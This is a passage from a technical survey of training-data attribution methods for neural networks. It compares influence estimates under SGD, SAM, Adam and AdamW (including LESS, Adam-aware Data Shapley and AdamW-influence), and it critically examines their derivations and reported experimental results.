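Ren and colleagues also changed the labels of 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and ranked the images by SAM-GIF. The lowest-scoring 40% contained over 90% of the wrong labels, whereas random inspection of as many images would be expected to find 40%. On their other data sets, the figure was about 80%. Removing the lowest-scoring quarter of the CIFAR-10 images raised accuracy by about six points. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, just the top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. The comparison is only rough, because the two experiments used different networks and different methods of choosing the wrong labels and ranking the images.

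To compare SAM-GIF directly with TRAK and EK-FAC, Ren and colleagues trained a wide ResNet for 60 epochs, to an accuracy of 0.813. They then removed the 10% of images that each method ranked lowest and retrained. Accuracy rose to 0.832 with both TRAK and EK-FAC, and to 0.842 with SAM-GIF. Editing the parameters with SAM-GIF instead of retraining gave 0.840 in about five seconds. SAM-GIF's lead of 0.010 is smaller than the 0.014 spread in its results.

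The comparison leaves out TracIn and a version of SAM-GIF that uses ordinary gradients. The main reason to have a separate method for SAM is that the perturbation should improve the ranking, and running that version would have shown whether it does.

### Evidence from other groups

No independent group appears to have tested the three formulas. The closest experiment is by Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. They argue that influence functions should work better where the loss is flat, because the linear estimate of the change in the query's loss is more accurate there. They trained a ResNet-34 with SGD on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real labelling mistakes, and then tuned it with SAM on clean validation images.

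The ordinary influence function became worse at finding wrong labels during this tuning, and its final score was 41.5%, where guessing scores 50%. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the validation gradients shrinking towards zero and the network no longer minimising the training loss. Both result from tuning on the validation set, so the score provides little evidence about networks trained with SAM from the start. Their replacement formula scored 96.5%, or 95.9% when they tuned the network without SAM, so SAM added little.

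SAM does not always produce a flatter minimum. It did on CIFAR-100 in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization* (Kim, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023), where the Hessian's eigenvalues summed to 84 for SAM and 308 for SGD. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that SAM, weight decay and data augmentation often lead to sharper minima, sometimes with better performance on new data.

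Kim and colleagues also estimated influence scores for CIFAR-100 networks trained with SAM by comparing networks trained with and without each example. Unusual but correctly labelled images, such as close-ups of a tiger's head, influenced test predictions more under SAM than under SGD. SAM's accuracy gains came mostly from unusual test images that depend on a handful of training images. The SGD scores came from an earlier public release, so other differences in training may explain part of the contrast. A proper test of SAM-IF, SAM-HIF or SAM-GIF would need retraining scores like these, but nobody seems to have made the comparison.

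## Adam: corrections to a single training step, 2024 to 2026

TracIn, In-Run Data Shapley and the data value embeddings score examples using the SGD update rule, although most language models are trained with Adam or AdamW. Adam's denominator includes the square of the whole minibatch's gradient, so an example's contribution to a step depends on the other examples. If two examples contribute $a$ and $b$ to one coordinate of the gradient, that square is $a^2+2ab+b^2$, and the $2ab$ term can't be attributed to either example alone.

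How much this matters depends on the size of the gradients. The table shows the steps, in units of the learning rate, for one parameter late in training, when bias correction no longer has any effect. The parameter has a stored second moment of 1 and no stored momentum, with the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$. Two examples contribute equally to the minibatch's gradient.

| Each example's contribution | Step with one example | Twice that step | Actual step with both |
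|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.2000 | 0.1997 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.91 | 1.69 |
| 30 | 2.18 | 4.35 | 2.80 |

When gradients are of the usual size, the steps Adam would take on two examples separately add up to almost exactly the step it would take on both together, but their sum is more than 50% too large when the gradients are 30 times as large. In the extreme case, the first step of training, both examples together move the parameter no further than either would alone.

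### How Adam can reverse a ranking

Dividing by Adam's denominator can change which example matters more, even if the denominator hardly changes during a step. Suppose the query's gradient is $(1,1)$, and Adam divides the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1 because past gradients were large in the first and small in the second.

| Example | Gradient | SGD score | Direction after Adam's division | Adam score |
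|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | 10 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 10) | 10 |

Each score is the dot product with the query's gradient. A ranks first under SGD and B under Adam, so changing the overall learning rate could not turn one set of scores into the other. The query's gradient is not divided, because it only converts parameter movement into a change in loss. Dividing it as well, as TrackStar does, would give scores of 0.1 and 100 before normalisation.

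### LESS

Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, used this idea to choose data for fine-tuning language models. For a training example $z$, they compute the direction in which Adam would move the parameters if $z$ were the whole minibatch:

$$\Gamma(z,\theta)=\frac{\hat m(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v(z)+\varepsilon}} .$$

Both moments combine a stored average with the gradient of $z$. The score is

$$\sum_i\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q;\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big),$$

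where $\theta_i$ is the checkpoint after epoch $i$ and $\bar\eta_i$ is that epoch's average learning rate. *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, treats LESS as TracIn applied to preconditioned gradients, with a cosine instead of a dot product.

An example's gradient is an average over its tokens, and averages over few tokens tend to be longer vectors, so dot products favour short examples. Xia and colleagues found that this bias made the selected data markedly worse. The cosine removes the bias by ignoring vector length, but this means it also ignores how far an example moves the model. Without momentum, A and B in the example above would tie at 0.71 under either optimiser.

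Computing $\Gamma$ requires Adam's stored moments, which depend on the data used so far, while the purpose of the method is to choose those data. LESS gets round this with a short preliminary run:

1. Fine-tune the model on a random 5% of the candidates for four epochs, training only LoRA adapters, and save a checkpoint after each epoch.
2. Compute $\Gamma$ for every candidate at every checkpoint, and project it to 8,192 numbers.
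3. Average the gradients of a few examples of each target task, and give each candidate its highest score on any task.
4. Train the final model on the 5% of candidates with the highest scores.

*Efficient Data Selection at Scale via Influence Distillation* (2025) also takes Adam's moments from a warm-up phase.

Xia and colleagues chose training data from about 270,000 instruction examples and tested the resulting models on MMLU, TyDi QA (questions in several languages) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). Each cell gives the scores for models trained on a random 5% of the data, on the 5% chosen with LESS, and on all of it.

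| Model | MMLU | TyDi QA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 46.5 / 50.2 / 51.6 | 52.7 / 56.2 / 54.0 | 38.9 / 41.5 / 43.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.4 / 54.0 / 54.5 | 53.0 / 54.6 / 54.3 | 47.0 / 50.6 / 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 60.0 / 61.8 / 60.4 | 56.9 / 60.3 / 57.7 | 54.5 / 56.0 / 53.0 |

LESS beat random selection in all nine cases and training on the full data set in five. Data chosen with the 7-billion-parameter Llama also worked well for the other two models. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor.

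Adam's formula accounts for only a small part of this success. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, where the preliminary run used all the candidate data, the average over the three benchmarks was 46.0 for random data, 49.7 for data chosen with SGD scores and 50.5 for data chosen with Adam scores. On TyDi QA, the SGD scores did slightly better. Replacing $\Gamma$ with the sign of the gradient, which approximates Adam's earliest steps, gave an average of 47.8. The preliminary run mattered more, since SGD scores computed without it gave only 46.2.

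Xia and colleagues justify scoring examples one at a time by noting that the gradient of an SGD minibatch is the average of its examples' gradients. They say that an analogous formula for Adam is straightforward, which is true only if Adam's denominator is held fixed. They also acknowledge that two identical examples would get equally high scores, as if the second helped as much as the first.

These 2024 results come from models that are now old, and a later test was less favourable. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, separated how a method represents examples from how it selects them. They sorted candidates into ten groups by distance from the target examples and trained Llama 2 7B on 500 examples from each group. Distance reliably predicted the loss on the target examples only when it was measured with LESS's gradients. But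 a lower loss did not always mean better answers. The group that an ordinary text encoder placed closest to the target examples did better than LESS's closest group on four of five tasks.

Nayak and colleagues varied the number of selected examples from 500 to 10,000. LESS's gradients gave the best results on three of the five tasks, but random subsets often matched popular selection methods, especially at the larger sizes. With a newer pool of candidates, simpler representations matched or beat LESS. LESS's original rule for picking examples also did poorly compared with taking the best match for each target example in turn.

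### Adam-aware In-Run Data Shapley

Ding and colleagues carried the one-step game of In-Run Data Shapley over to Adam. The payoff for a subset of the minibatch is still the fall in the query's loss after one step on that subset, but the step now follows Adam's rule. Their fixed-state assumption is that every subset starts from the same stored moments, $m_{t-1}$ and $v_{t-1}$. With $g_q$ for the query's gradient and the signs changed so that a positive value means the example helped, their first-order value for $z$ is

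$$\phi_z^{(t)}=\eta_t\,g_q^\top\,\frac{\hat m_t(z)}{\sqrt{\hat v_t(z)}+\varepsilon},$$

where the moments are again those Adam would have if $z$ were the whole minibatch.

According to the proof, adding $z$ to any subset changes the payoff by exactly this amount, which would make it the Shapley value. But Adam's steps are not additive, even with the old moments held fixed, because the new denominator still contains the square of the subset's total gradient. In the last row of the first table, each example moves the parameter by 2.18 when used alone, but its Shapley share of the joint step is 1.40.

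To make the calculation fast, Ding and colleagues then approximate the denominator by a straight line. Let $A_t=\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\varepsilon$ be the denominator before the step and $g_z$ the gradient of $z$. With steps now counted from one,

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}\approx\frac{1}{A_t}-\frac{C_v\,g_z^2}{2A_t^3},\qquad C_v=\frac{1-\beta_2}{1-\beta_2^t}.$$

The numerator is already a sum of old and new parts:

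$$\hat m_t=C_1m_{t-1}+C_2g_z,\qquad C_1=\frac{\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t},\quad C_2=\frac{1-\beta_1}{1-\beta_1^t}.$$

Multiplying the two expressions gives four terms. Ding and colleagues drop the two that contain the square or cube of $g_z$, which leaves

$$\phi_z^{(t)}\approx\underbrace{\eta_t\,C_1\,g_q^\top\frac{m_{t-1}}{A_t}}_{\text{history term}}+\underbrace{\eta_t\,C_2\,g_q^\top\frac{g_z}{A_t}}_{\text{gradient term}} .$$

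Both dropped terms came from the correction to the denominator, so the linearisation has no effect on the final formula, and keeping the old denominator would give the same result. *OPUS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), published in the same month, keeps the old denominator in its method for choosing pretraining data.

The error from this shortcut depends on the example's gradient and on the stage of training. The dropped terms are $C_vg_z^2/(2A_t^2)$ times the size of the remaining terms. After several thousand steps, $C_v$ is close to 0.001, so a gradient equal to the denominator $A_t$ causes an error of 0.05%, and one ten times as large causes an error of 5%. At step 10, $C_v$ is about 0.1, and the same gradients cause errors of 5% and 500%. Consistent with this, the shortcut's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.980 with the exact scores in the main test, but only 0.750 for 50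 random examples in the first ten steps.

Ding and colleagues defend the shortcut by showing that the ratio of Adam's two moments, $\hat m/(\sqrt{\hat v}+\varepsilon)$, soon settles at a median of around 0.01. But this ratio can be small because gradients of opposite signs cancel in the first moment. The shortcut's error depends on the size of the individual example's gradient, which may still be large.

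### What the history term does

The history term is the same for every example in the minibatch, so it cannot change their ranking within a step. Wang and colleagues leave it out of *OPUS* because they only compare candidates for the same step. But In-Run Data Shapley adds up values from different steps. Suppose one example has a gradient term of 0.002 and its minibatch has a history term of 0.01, while another has a gradient term of 0.001 and a history term of 0.03. The totals are 0.012 and 0.031, so the less useful example ranks higher because of when it appeared in training. Repeated epochs may even out some of these differences, but a single pass through the data does not.

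The term also breaks the axiom that values sum to the total. Suppose momentum alone would lower the query's loss by 0.03 in one step, and the gradients of a minibatch of 16 lower it by another 0.01. The formula gives each example the full 0.03, plus a gradient term computed as if that example's gradient were the whole minibatch's. These gradient terms average 0.01, so the 16 values add up to 0.64, but the loss falls by only 0.04.

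Dividing every value by 16 would correct the sum, but it would still credit the current examples with momentum from earlier minibatches. Shapley's axiom requires the values to add up to the payoff of the full minibatch minus the payoff of an empty one. Adam moves the parameters even when the minibatch is empty, because of its momentum, so the correct total here is 0.01. With a fixed denominator, the history term cancels out of every marginal contribution, and the Shapley value is

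$$\phi_z^{(t)}=\frac{\eta_t\,C_2}{|B_t|}\;g_q^\top\frac{g_z}{A_t}.$$

This is the Adam score from the two-coordinate example, multiplied by a constant. AdamW's weight decay cancels in the same way. Like the SGD version, the formula covers only a step's immediate effect. The training example's gradient also stays in both of Adam's moment estimates and influences later steps, an effect that Deng and colleagues take into account.

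### The ghost dot-product under Adam

The ghost dot-product for SGD relies on each example's gradient for a layer being an outer product of two vectors. Adam divides each entry by a different number, which usually destroys that structure. Ding and colleagues say that the standard ghost dot-product can compute the gradient term, but strictly it needs a modification. One can divide the query's gradient instead of the training example's, because $g_q^\top(g_z/A_t)=(g_q/A_t)^\top g_z$. If $W$ is the divided query gradient for a layer, each training example's score is $s_z^\top W a_z$, where $a_z$ and $s_z$ are its activation and error vectors.

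In the earlier example with $s_z=(1,2)$ and $a_z=(3,1)$, suppose Adam divides only the bottom-right entry, by 2. Then

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\1&-0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad s_z^\top Wa_z=(1,2)\cdot(4,\,2.5)=9 .$$

Multiplying the matching entries of the two gradients, halving the last product and adding the results also gives $6-2+6-1=9$. This approach forms one gradient for the query and none for the individual training examples.

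Ding and colleagues measured speed and memory on GPT-2 small, with minibatches of 16 texts of 1,024 tokens on one A100:

| Training | Examples per second | Peak memory (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW without attribution | 92.4 | 5,179 |
| With linearised ghost scores | 87.9 | 5,180 |
| With a separate gradient and Adam update for each example | 25.6 | 12,965 |

Attribution slowed training by about 5%, which is close to the 7% for first-order values under SGD.

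### Five correlations that measure different things

The experiments of Ding and colleagues produced the following Pearson correlations.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Data Shapley values from retraining with SGD and from retraining with Adam | 0.058 |
| Adam-aware scores and the measured effect of one Adam step | 0.999 |
| SGD scores and the measured effect of one Adam step | 0.843 |
| Linearised ghost scores and exact Adam-aware scores | 0.980 |
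| The same, in the first ten steps | 0.750 |

The correlation of 0.058 between SGD and Adam is based on truncated Monte Carlo estimates, which require retraining models on many subsets of the data. Such estimates are very noisy for neural networks. When Wang and Jia repeated their estimates for the same images, changing only the randomness of training, the results agreed hardly better than chance. A correlation near zero could therefore arise even if the optimiser made no difference. Ding and colleagues may be right to conclude that an example's value depends fundamentally on the optimiser, but supporting that conclusion would also require comparing two sets of estimates under the same optimiser.

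The correlations of 0.999 and 0.843 come from a single-step test, which compared each score with the change in loss after an actual Adam update. Accounting for Adam clearly helped, but the SGD scores were still useful. The test doesn't measure the effects of retraining, and like the formula, it assumes that an example can be valued by giving it a step of its own. It is also informative only for examples scored at the same step, because across steps the history term would vary in both the score and the measured effect, which would itself raise the correlation.

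The abstract gives a much lower correlation for SGD scores, about 0.11 with "true contributions under Adam". The introduction and conclusion repeat this figure, but the introduction also gives about 0.74 for what appears to be the same comparison. The paper does not link either number to a particular experiment. The 0.11 might come from its plot of scores from separate SGD and Adam runs, but that plot compares two training runs, not scores with true contributions. The best-documented figure for SGD scores on a single Adam step is 0.843.

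### Finding the source of a paraphrase

Ding and colleagues also repeated the paraphrase test from the original work on In-Run Data Shapley. They trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, on the first 10,000 lines of WikiText-2. They had another language model rewrite selected training texts and used each rewritten text as a query. The table gives the average rank of the original text among about 1,000 training texts.

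| Query | Adam-aware scores | SGD scores | Influence function | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same text | 3.4 | 166.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Light paraphrase | 6.6 | 150.0 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Heavier paraphrase | 96.6 | 192.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Similar topic | 69.4 | 233.0 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

Adam-aware scores did far better than SGD scores in every row. Word matching was slightly better than the Adam-aware scores on near-copies and light paraphrases, but worse on heavier paraphrases and similar topics. These results are the strongest evidence in the paper that the correction is useful, but the SGD scores are suspiciously poor. In the original test by Wang and colleagues, which used far more texts, SGD scores and influence functions both ranked the source first for exact copies and light paraphrases. The smaller model, the shorter texts or the implementation could be responsible for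 the difference, but not the optimiser, since both models were trained with a form of Adam.

### Removing low-scoring reviews

The last test used SST-2, a data set for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Ding and colleagues trained DistilBERT on 5,000 examples, removed those with the lowest scores, and retrained. They did this with AdamW, using Adam-aware scores, and with SGD, using SGD scores. The table gives accuracy on 872 validation examples, averaged over three seeds, and the gain over random removal in percentage points.

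| Share removed | AdamW, lowest scores | AdamW, random | Gain | SGD, lowest scores | SGD, random | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8876 | 0.8704 | 1.7 | 0.8392 | 0.8131 | 2.6 |
| 20% | 0.8716 | 0.8681 | 0.35 | 0.8228 | 0.7706 | 5.2 |
| 30% | 0.8681 | 0.8601 | 0.8 | 0.7117 | 0.6760 | 3.6 |

Accuracy was lower in the SGD runs, which Ding and colleagues take as support for optimiser-aware attribution. It was also lower with SGD when they removed examples at random, so the main reason is that SGD trained this network less well. The gain over random removal is the better measure of the scores, and it was larger with SGD at every removal rate. The gain of 0.35 points for AdamW amounts to three validation examples.

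The table cannot show whether SGD scores are a poor guide for Adam training, because no run removed the examples with the lowest SGD scores and then retrained with AdamW. An experiment on DistilGPT-2 also leaves this untested. Removing the 20% of training examples with the lowest Adam-aware scores gave a lower validation loss than removing a random 20%, but no run removed examples by SGD score.

### Scores that match the optimiser and scores that select well

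In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) tested whether the score used to choose pretraining data should match the optimiser training the model. At each step, their method draws more candidates than it needs, scores them with a fixed optimiser state, and favours those with high scores. They tried five optimisers on language models with 124 million and 720 million parameters, and sometimes scored the data with one optimiser's formula while training with another. AdamW's formula gave the best selection even when the model was trained with Muon, an optimiser that transforms each layer's update as a whole matrix instead of rescaling its entries separately.

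Their explanation is that selection depends on differences between the candidates' scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, keeping the best half raises the average score by about $0.8\,\sigma$. A formula that gives all candidates nearly the same score is therefore of little use for selection, even if it describes the optimiser accurately.

Lion, an optimiser that uses only the sign of each coordinate, shows how this can happen. If it gives momentum a weight of 0.9 and the new gradient 0.1, and a coordinate's momentum is 1, the sign changes only if the new gradient is below $-9$. Almost every candidate then leads to the same step. An exact score would correctly show that the choice of example hardly affects this step, but would give no basis for choosing between candidates.

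In *OPUS*, Wang and colleagues report an average accuracy 2.2% above random selection on ten benchmarks, with 4.7% more computation. Like the results for LESS, this shows that the scores can be used to select useful data. It is only weak evidence that they measure an example's effect under Adam, because Fan and colleagues found that a score designed for a different optimiser can lead to better data selection than one designed for the optimiser used in training.

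## AdamW: carrying a removed example through the optimiser's memory, 2026

LESS and the Adam-aware version of In-Run Data Shapley estimate an example's effect on the step that uses it. But the example's gradient stays in both of AdamW's moments, so leaving the example out also changes later steps, even if the loss has no curvature and every later gradient stays the same.

Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated the delay that the first moment causes. When bias correction no longer matters over the last $K$ steps of a run and all gradients are held fixed, a gradient used at the $r$-th of these steps has had only a fraction $1-\beta_1^{K-r+1}$ of its full effect by the end. With $\beta_1=0.9$ and $K=16$, the fraction is 0.815 for the first gradient and 0.100 for the last. Under plain SGD it is 1 for all of them, so an SGD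 formula overstates the influence of the last examples in an AdamW run.

The second moment acts more slowly than the first. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been 1 for so long that both moments equal 1. Each step then moves the parameter by one learning rate. In one minibatch, half of the gradient comes from example $z$. Without $z$, the first moment falls, which reduces the parameter's movement by 0.5 learning rates, nearly all of it within a few dozen steps. The second moment also falls, by 0.00075 with $\beta_2=0.999$, which makes the following steps slightly longer. This restores 0.19 learning rates of the lost movement over the next 690 steps and 0.375 in the long run. Removing $z$ therefore reduces the parameter's total movement by 0.125 learning rates, a quarter of the initial reduction.

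### Parameters and moments as one system

Deng and colleagues derived AdamW-influence, an estimate of the trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect that includes both delays. For SGD, the derivation can start from the missing part of the parameter update, because that part is proportional to the example's gradient. Under AdamW it is not, so they remove the gradient itself. If minibatch $B_s$ contains $z$, let $g_z=\nabla\ell(z;\theta_s)/|B_s|$ and replace the minibatch's gradient $g_s$ with $g_s-\alpha g_z$. Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the example. With a dot for the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ at zero, the moments change by

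$$\dot m_s=-(1-\beta_1)\,g_z,\qquad \dot v_s=-2(1-\beta_2)\,g_s\,g_z ,$$

where products apply to each coordinate separately. The second formula contains $g_s$ because AdamW squares the whole minibatch's gradient.

Differentiating AdamW's update gives the change in the parameters:

$$\dot\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\dot\theta_t-\eta_t\big(D_t\,\dot{\hat m}_t-S_t\,\dot{\hat v}_t\big),$$

$$D_t=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon},\qquad S_t=\frac{\hat m_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon)^2}.$$

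This holds at step $s$, where $\dot\theta_s=0$, and at every later step. After step $s$ the two runs use the same minibatches, so their gradients differ only because their parameters do. That difference is $\dot g_t=H_t\dot\theta_t$, and the moments follow

$$\dot m_t=(1-\beta_1)\,\dot g_t+\beta_1\dot m_{t-1},\qquad \dot v_t=2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\,\dot g_t+\beta_2\dot v_{t-1}.$$

Every equation is linear in the three changes. Stacking them into one vector, $Z_t=(\dot\theta_t,\dot m_{t-1},\dot v_{t-1})$, gives $Z_{t+1}=A_tZ_t$. Without curvature, the matrix is

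$$A_t=\begin{pmatrix}(1-\eta_t\lambda)I&-E_t&F_t\\[2pt]0&\beta_1I&0\\0&0&\beta_2I\end{pmatrix},\qquad E_t=\frac{\eta_t\beta_1D_t}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}},\quad F_t=\frac{\eta_t\beta_2S_t}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}.$$

The top row describes how changes stored in the moments move the parameters, and the lower rows describe how those stored changes decay. Curvature adds terms only to the first column.

The estimated change in the final parameters is the first block of $A_{T-1}\cdots A_{s+1}Z_{s+1}$. Computing it forwards would take a separate pass for each example. AdamW-influence instead starts at the end of the run with the matrix $W=(I\;\;0\;\;0)$, which picks out the parameters. Working back through the steps, it multiplies $W$ by the initial change $Z$ of each example in the minibatch to get that example's estimate, then replaces $W$ with $WA_t$. One backward pass covers all the training examples. AdamW-influence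 approximates the Hessian with products of the examples' gradients, as the data value embeddings of Wang and colleagues do.

The formula reduces to the SGD formula when $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\lambda$ are zero and AdamW's denominator is 1, so that $D_t=I$ and $S_t=0$. The initial change is then $\eta_sg_z$, and each later step multiplies it by $I-\eta_tH_t$, as in Hara and colleagues' method. Setting the decay rates to zero is not enough, because Adam would then divide each gradient by its own size.

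The first training step provides another check. If $\varepsilon$ is negligible, the terms with $D$ and $S$ cancel at that step, which matches the zero that exact differentiation gives. The closed formula that Deng and colleagues print for the initial change would fail this check because it omits the factors $1-\beta_1$ and $1-\beta_2$, which makes its two terms 10 and 1,000 times too large at the usual settings. Their algorithm includes both factors, so the omission is probably a slip in the text.

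### Threefold cost and random masks

For a model with $p$ parameters, $W$ has $3p$ columns instead of the $p$ in the SGD version, so it takes three times the memory and about three times the computation per step. The stored result for each training example is still $p$ numbers.

Neither version can run on all the parameters of a large model, since even the smaller matrix would have $1.5\times10^{16}$ entries for GPT-2 small. The SGD version needs only dot products of gradients, so it can use random projection to avoid this problem. For AdamW, projection would mix the coordinates before each could be divided by its own denominator. Suppose the denominators are 10 and 0.1, and a projection adds the two coordinates. The gradients $(10,\,0.1)$ and $(10.1,\,0)$ both become 10.1. But AdamW's division turns them into $(1,1)$ and $(1.01,0)$, which are quite different steps.

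Deng and colleagues therefore use a random mask, which keeps a fixed subset of the coordinates and discards the rest. Each kept coordinate retains its own denominator, but the mask also discards every interaction between a kept coordinate and a dropped one. For language models, where only a tiny fraction of coordinates fits in memory, they average the scores from ten masks.

### Agreement with replayed runs

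To test the method, Deng and colleagues left randomly chosen examples out of one training step each, replayed the rest of the run, and measured the change in validation loss. The table gives the Spearman correlation between estimated and measured effects across the removed examples, averaged over the validation examples. All models were trained with AdamW.

| Model and data | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
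|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.294 | 0.242 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | $10^{-4}$ | 0.511 | 0.122 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.825 | 0.432 |
| | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, Alpaca instructions | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
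| | $2\times10^{-6}$ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
| | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

The MNIST tests used 200 removed images, 500 validation images and ten runs. The language-model tests used 50 removed examples, 256 validation examples and five runs.

AdamW-influence did better in every row, but the percentage gains are misleading. The largest, 500%, is a rise in correlation from 0.015 to 0.090, and the smallest, 10%, is a rise from 0.715 to 0.786. The absolute gains are nearly equal, but the correlation is high enough to produce a useful ranking only in the second case. At a learning rate of $10^{-2}$, AdamW-influence scored below 0.05 on both MNIST networks.

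The high MNIST correlations also come from networks that had hardly been trained. One pass through 4,992 images in batches of 64 takes 78 steps. With these settings, an AdamW step moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate, so at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ no parameter could move by much more than 0.0008 in total. Deng and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-3}$ and 20 epochs when they wanted well-trained MNIST networks for their data-selection experiments. At that learning rate, the table shows correlations of 0.205 and 0.090 after only one epoch.

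Low learning rates are normal in fine-tuning, so the language-model results are more relevant to practice. But the Llama run was very short. Its 512 examples in batches of 8 give 64 steps, and the learning rate was supposed to warm up over 100, so it never reached the values in the table.

When the MNIST networks were trained with SGD, the ranking of the two methods reversed. At $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence scored 0.707 and 0.808, and AdamW-influence 0.047 and 0.036. The gains in the table therefore come from matching the formula to the optimiser, and AdamW-influence is not a better method in general. (The SGD scores are not comparable with those in the table, because the same learning rate usually moves parameters much further under AdamW.)

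### Sources of the remaining error

Deng and colleagues divide attribution error into three classes. Configuration errors arise when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one that produced the model, such as one with a different optimiser, minibatches or learning-rate schedule. A training log is enough to correct all of these except the optimiser. Algorithmic errors come from approximations in the method, such as treating the effect of a removal as linear. System errors come from rounding and from processors that can give different results for the same calculation, and they also affect retraining.

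Deng and colleagues measured the three classes of error on the fully connected MNIST network. Switching to AdamW-influence removed a larger share of the total error at low learning rates and near the end of training. Almost all of the remaining error was in the estimated parameter change, and very little came from converting that change into a change in loss. They attribute the error in the parameter change to the linear approximation, but their estimate also replaces the Hessian with products of gradients, and they did not measure the two effects separately.

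The error grows with the learning rate, because larger steps move the parameters further, where a linear estimate is less accurate. It also grows with the number of steps left in the run, because each one adds its own error. Extra steps reduce accuracy more when the learning rate is high. For GPT-2, doubling the training text, and so the number of steps, lowered the correlation from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. On MNIST, AdamW-influence ranked the examples in a minibatch almost perfectly at all three learning rates tested when the minibatch was used in the last few steps.

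To find out which scores to distrust without retraining, Deng and colleagues derived a proxy for the error. For parameter $i$, step $t$ adds an error of roughly

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}}\,\lVert\dot\theta_t\rVert^2+\frac{\eta_t}{\hat v_{t,i}}\,\dot g_{t,i}^{\,2},$$

where $\dot g_{t,i}$ is again the change in the minibatch's gradient. The proxy adds these errors up over the remaining steps. The first term comes from changes in the loss's curvature and would be present under any optimiser. The second comes from AdamW's division. On the two MNIST networks, each at two learning rates, the proxy had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error in the parameters, measured for all 4,992 training images.

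That is a strong result, but part of it may be trivial, because both terms grow with the square of the estimated change and examples with large effects tend to have large errors. Deng and colleagues do not report how well the size of the estimated change alone would predict the error. Their derivation also assumes that a minibatch's gradient never exceeds the square root of the second moment, but a sudden spike can be about 30 times larger when $\beta_2=0.999$, so the proxy could be too low where the estimate is worst.

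### Perturbing a whole minibatch

In *Finite-Horizon Input-Output Dynamics of Minibatch Perturbations in AdamW*, Liu and Li (2026) studied the same linear system, but to find out how an unusual minibatch affects the loss several steps later, for example by causing a sudden spike. They compared pairs of runs that differ in the gradient at one step and share all later minibatches.

A change stored only in one of AdamW's moments doesn't affect the loss until the next update changes the parameters, and its effect can grow before it fades. Let $a$ be the share of a parameter change that remains after one step. In a model with one parameter and fixed coefficients, the effect of a change in the first moment grows by a factor of $a+\beta_1$ between the first two steps in which it appears. With $a=0.98$ and $\beta_1=0.9$, it nearly doubles. In simulations with quadratic losses, changes to the parameters,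 the first moment and the second moment had their largest effects after about 6, 16 and 26 steps respectively.

On CIFAR-10, Liu and Li replaced one minibatch's gradient with another's and followed the loss for 12 steps. They tried 12 replacements for each of 16 trained copies of two networks. The linear system approximates each replacement's effect by following the moments. Its rankings had a correlation of 0.888 with the replacements' actual largest effects on the loss for a convolutional network and 0.762 for a fully connected one. Ranking the replacements by their exact effect after one step gave correlations of only 0.545 and 0.566.

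The experiments also show that the linear approximation becomes less accurate as the perturbation grows. In the quadratic simulations, its error was about 5% of the response when the perturbation was an eighth of its full size and 55% at full size. This is less of a concern for attribution, because removing one example from a batch of 64 usually changes the gradient much less than replacing the whole batch.

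The convolutional network had a further problem because its ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and so have a kink. In a smooth network, halving a perturbation should cut the error to a quarter. This held for the convolutional network after one step, but after 12 steps halving the perturbation roughly halved the error, because more and more units had crossed the kink. Both MNIST networks that Deng and colleagues tested use ReLU units, while GPT-2's activation function is smooth, which may be one reason why the estimates for GPT-2 were better at the same learning rate.

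Liu and Li also tested Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters and found median rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.83. They used a single seed and eight replacement minibatches per condition. They estimated the linear response by applying small perturbations and measuring the result, so these tests support the linear approximation but not the matrix formulas.

### Choosing data $K$ steps ahead

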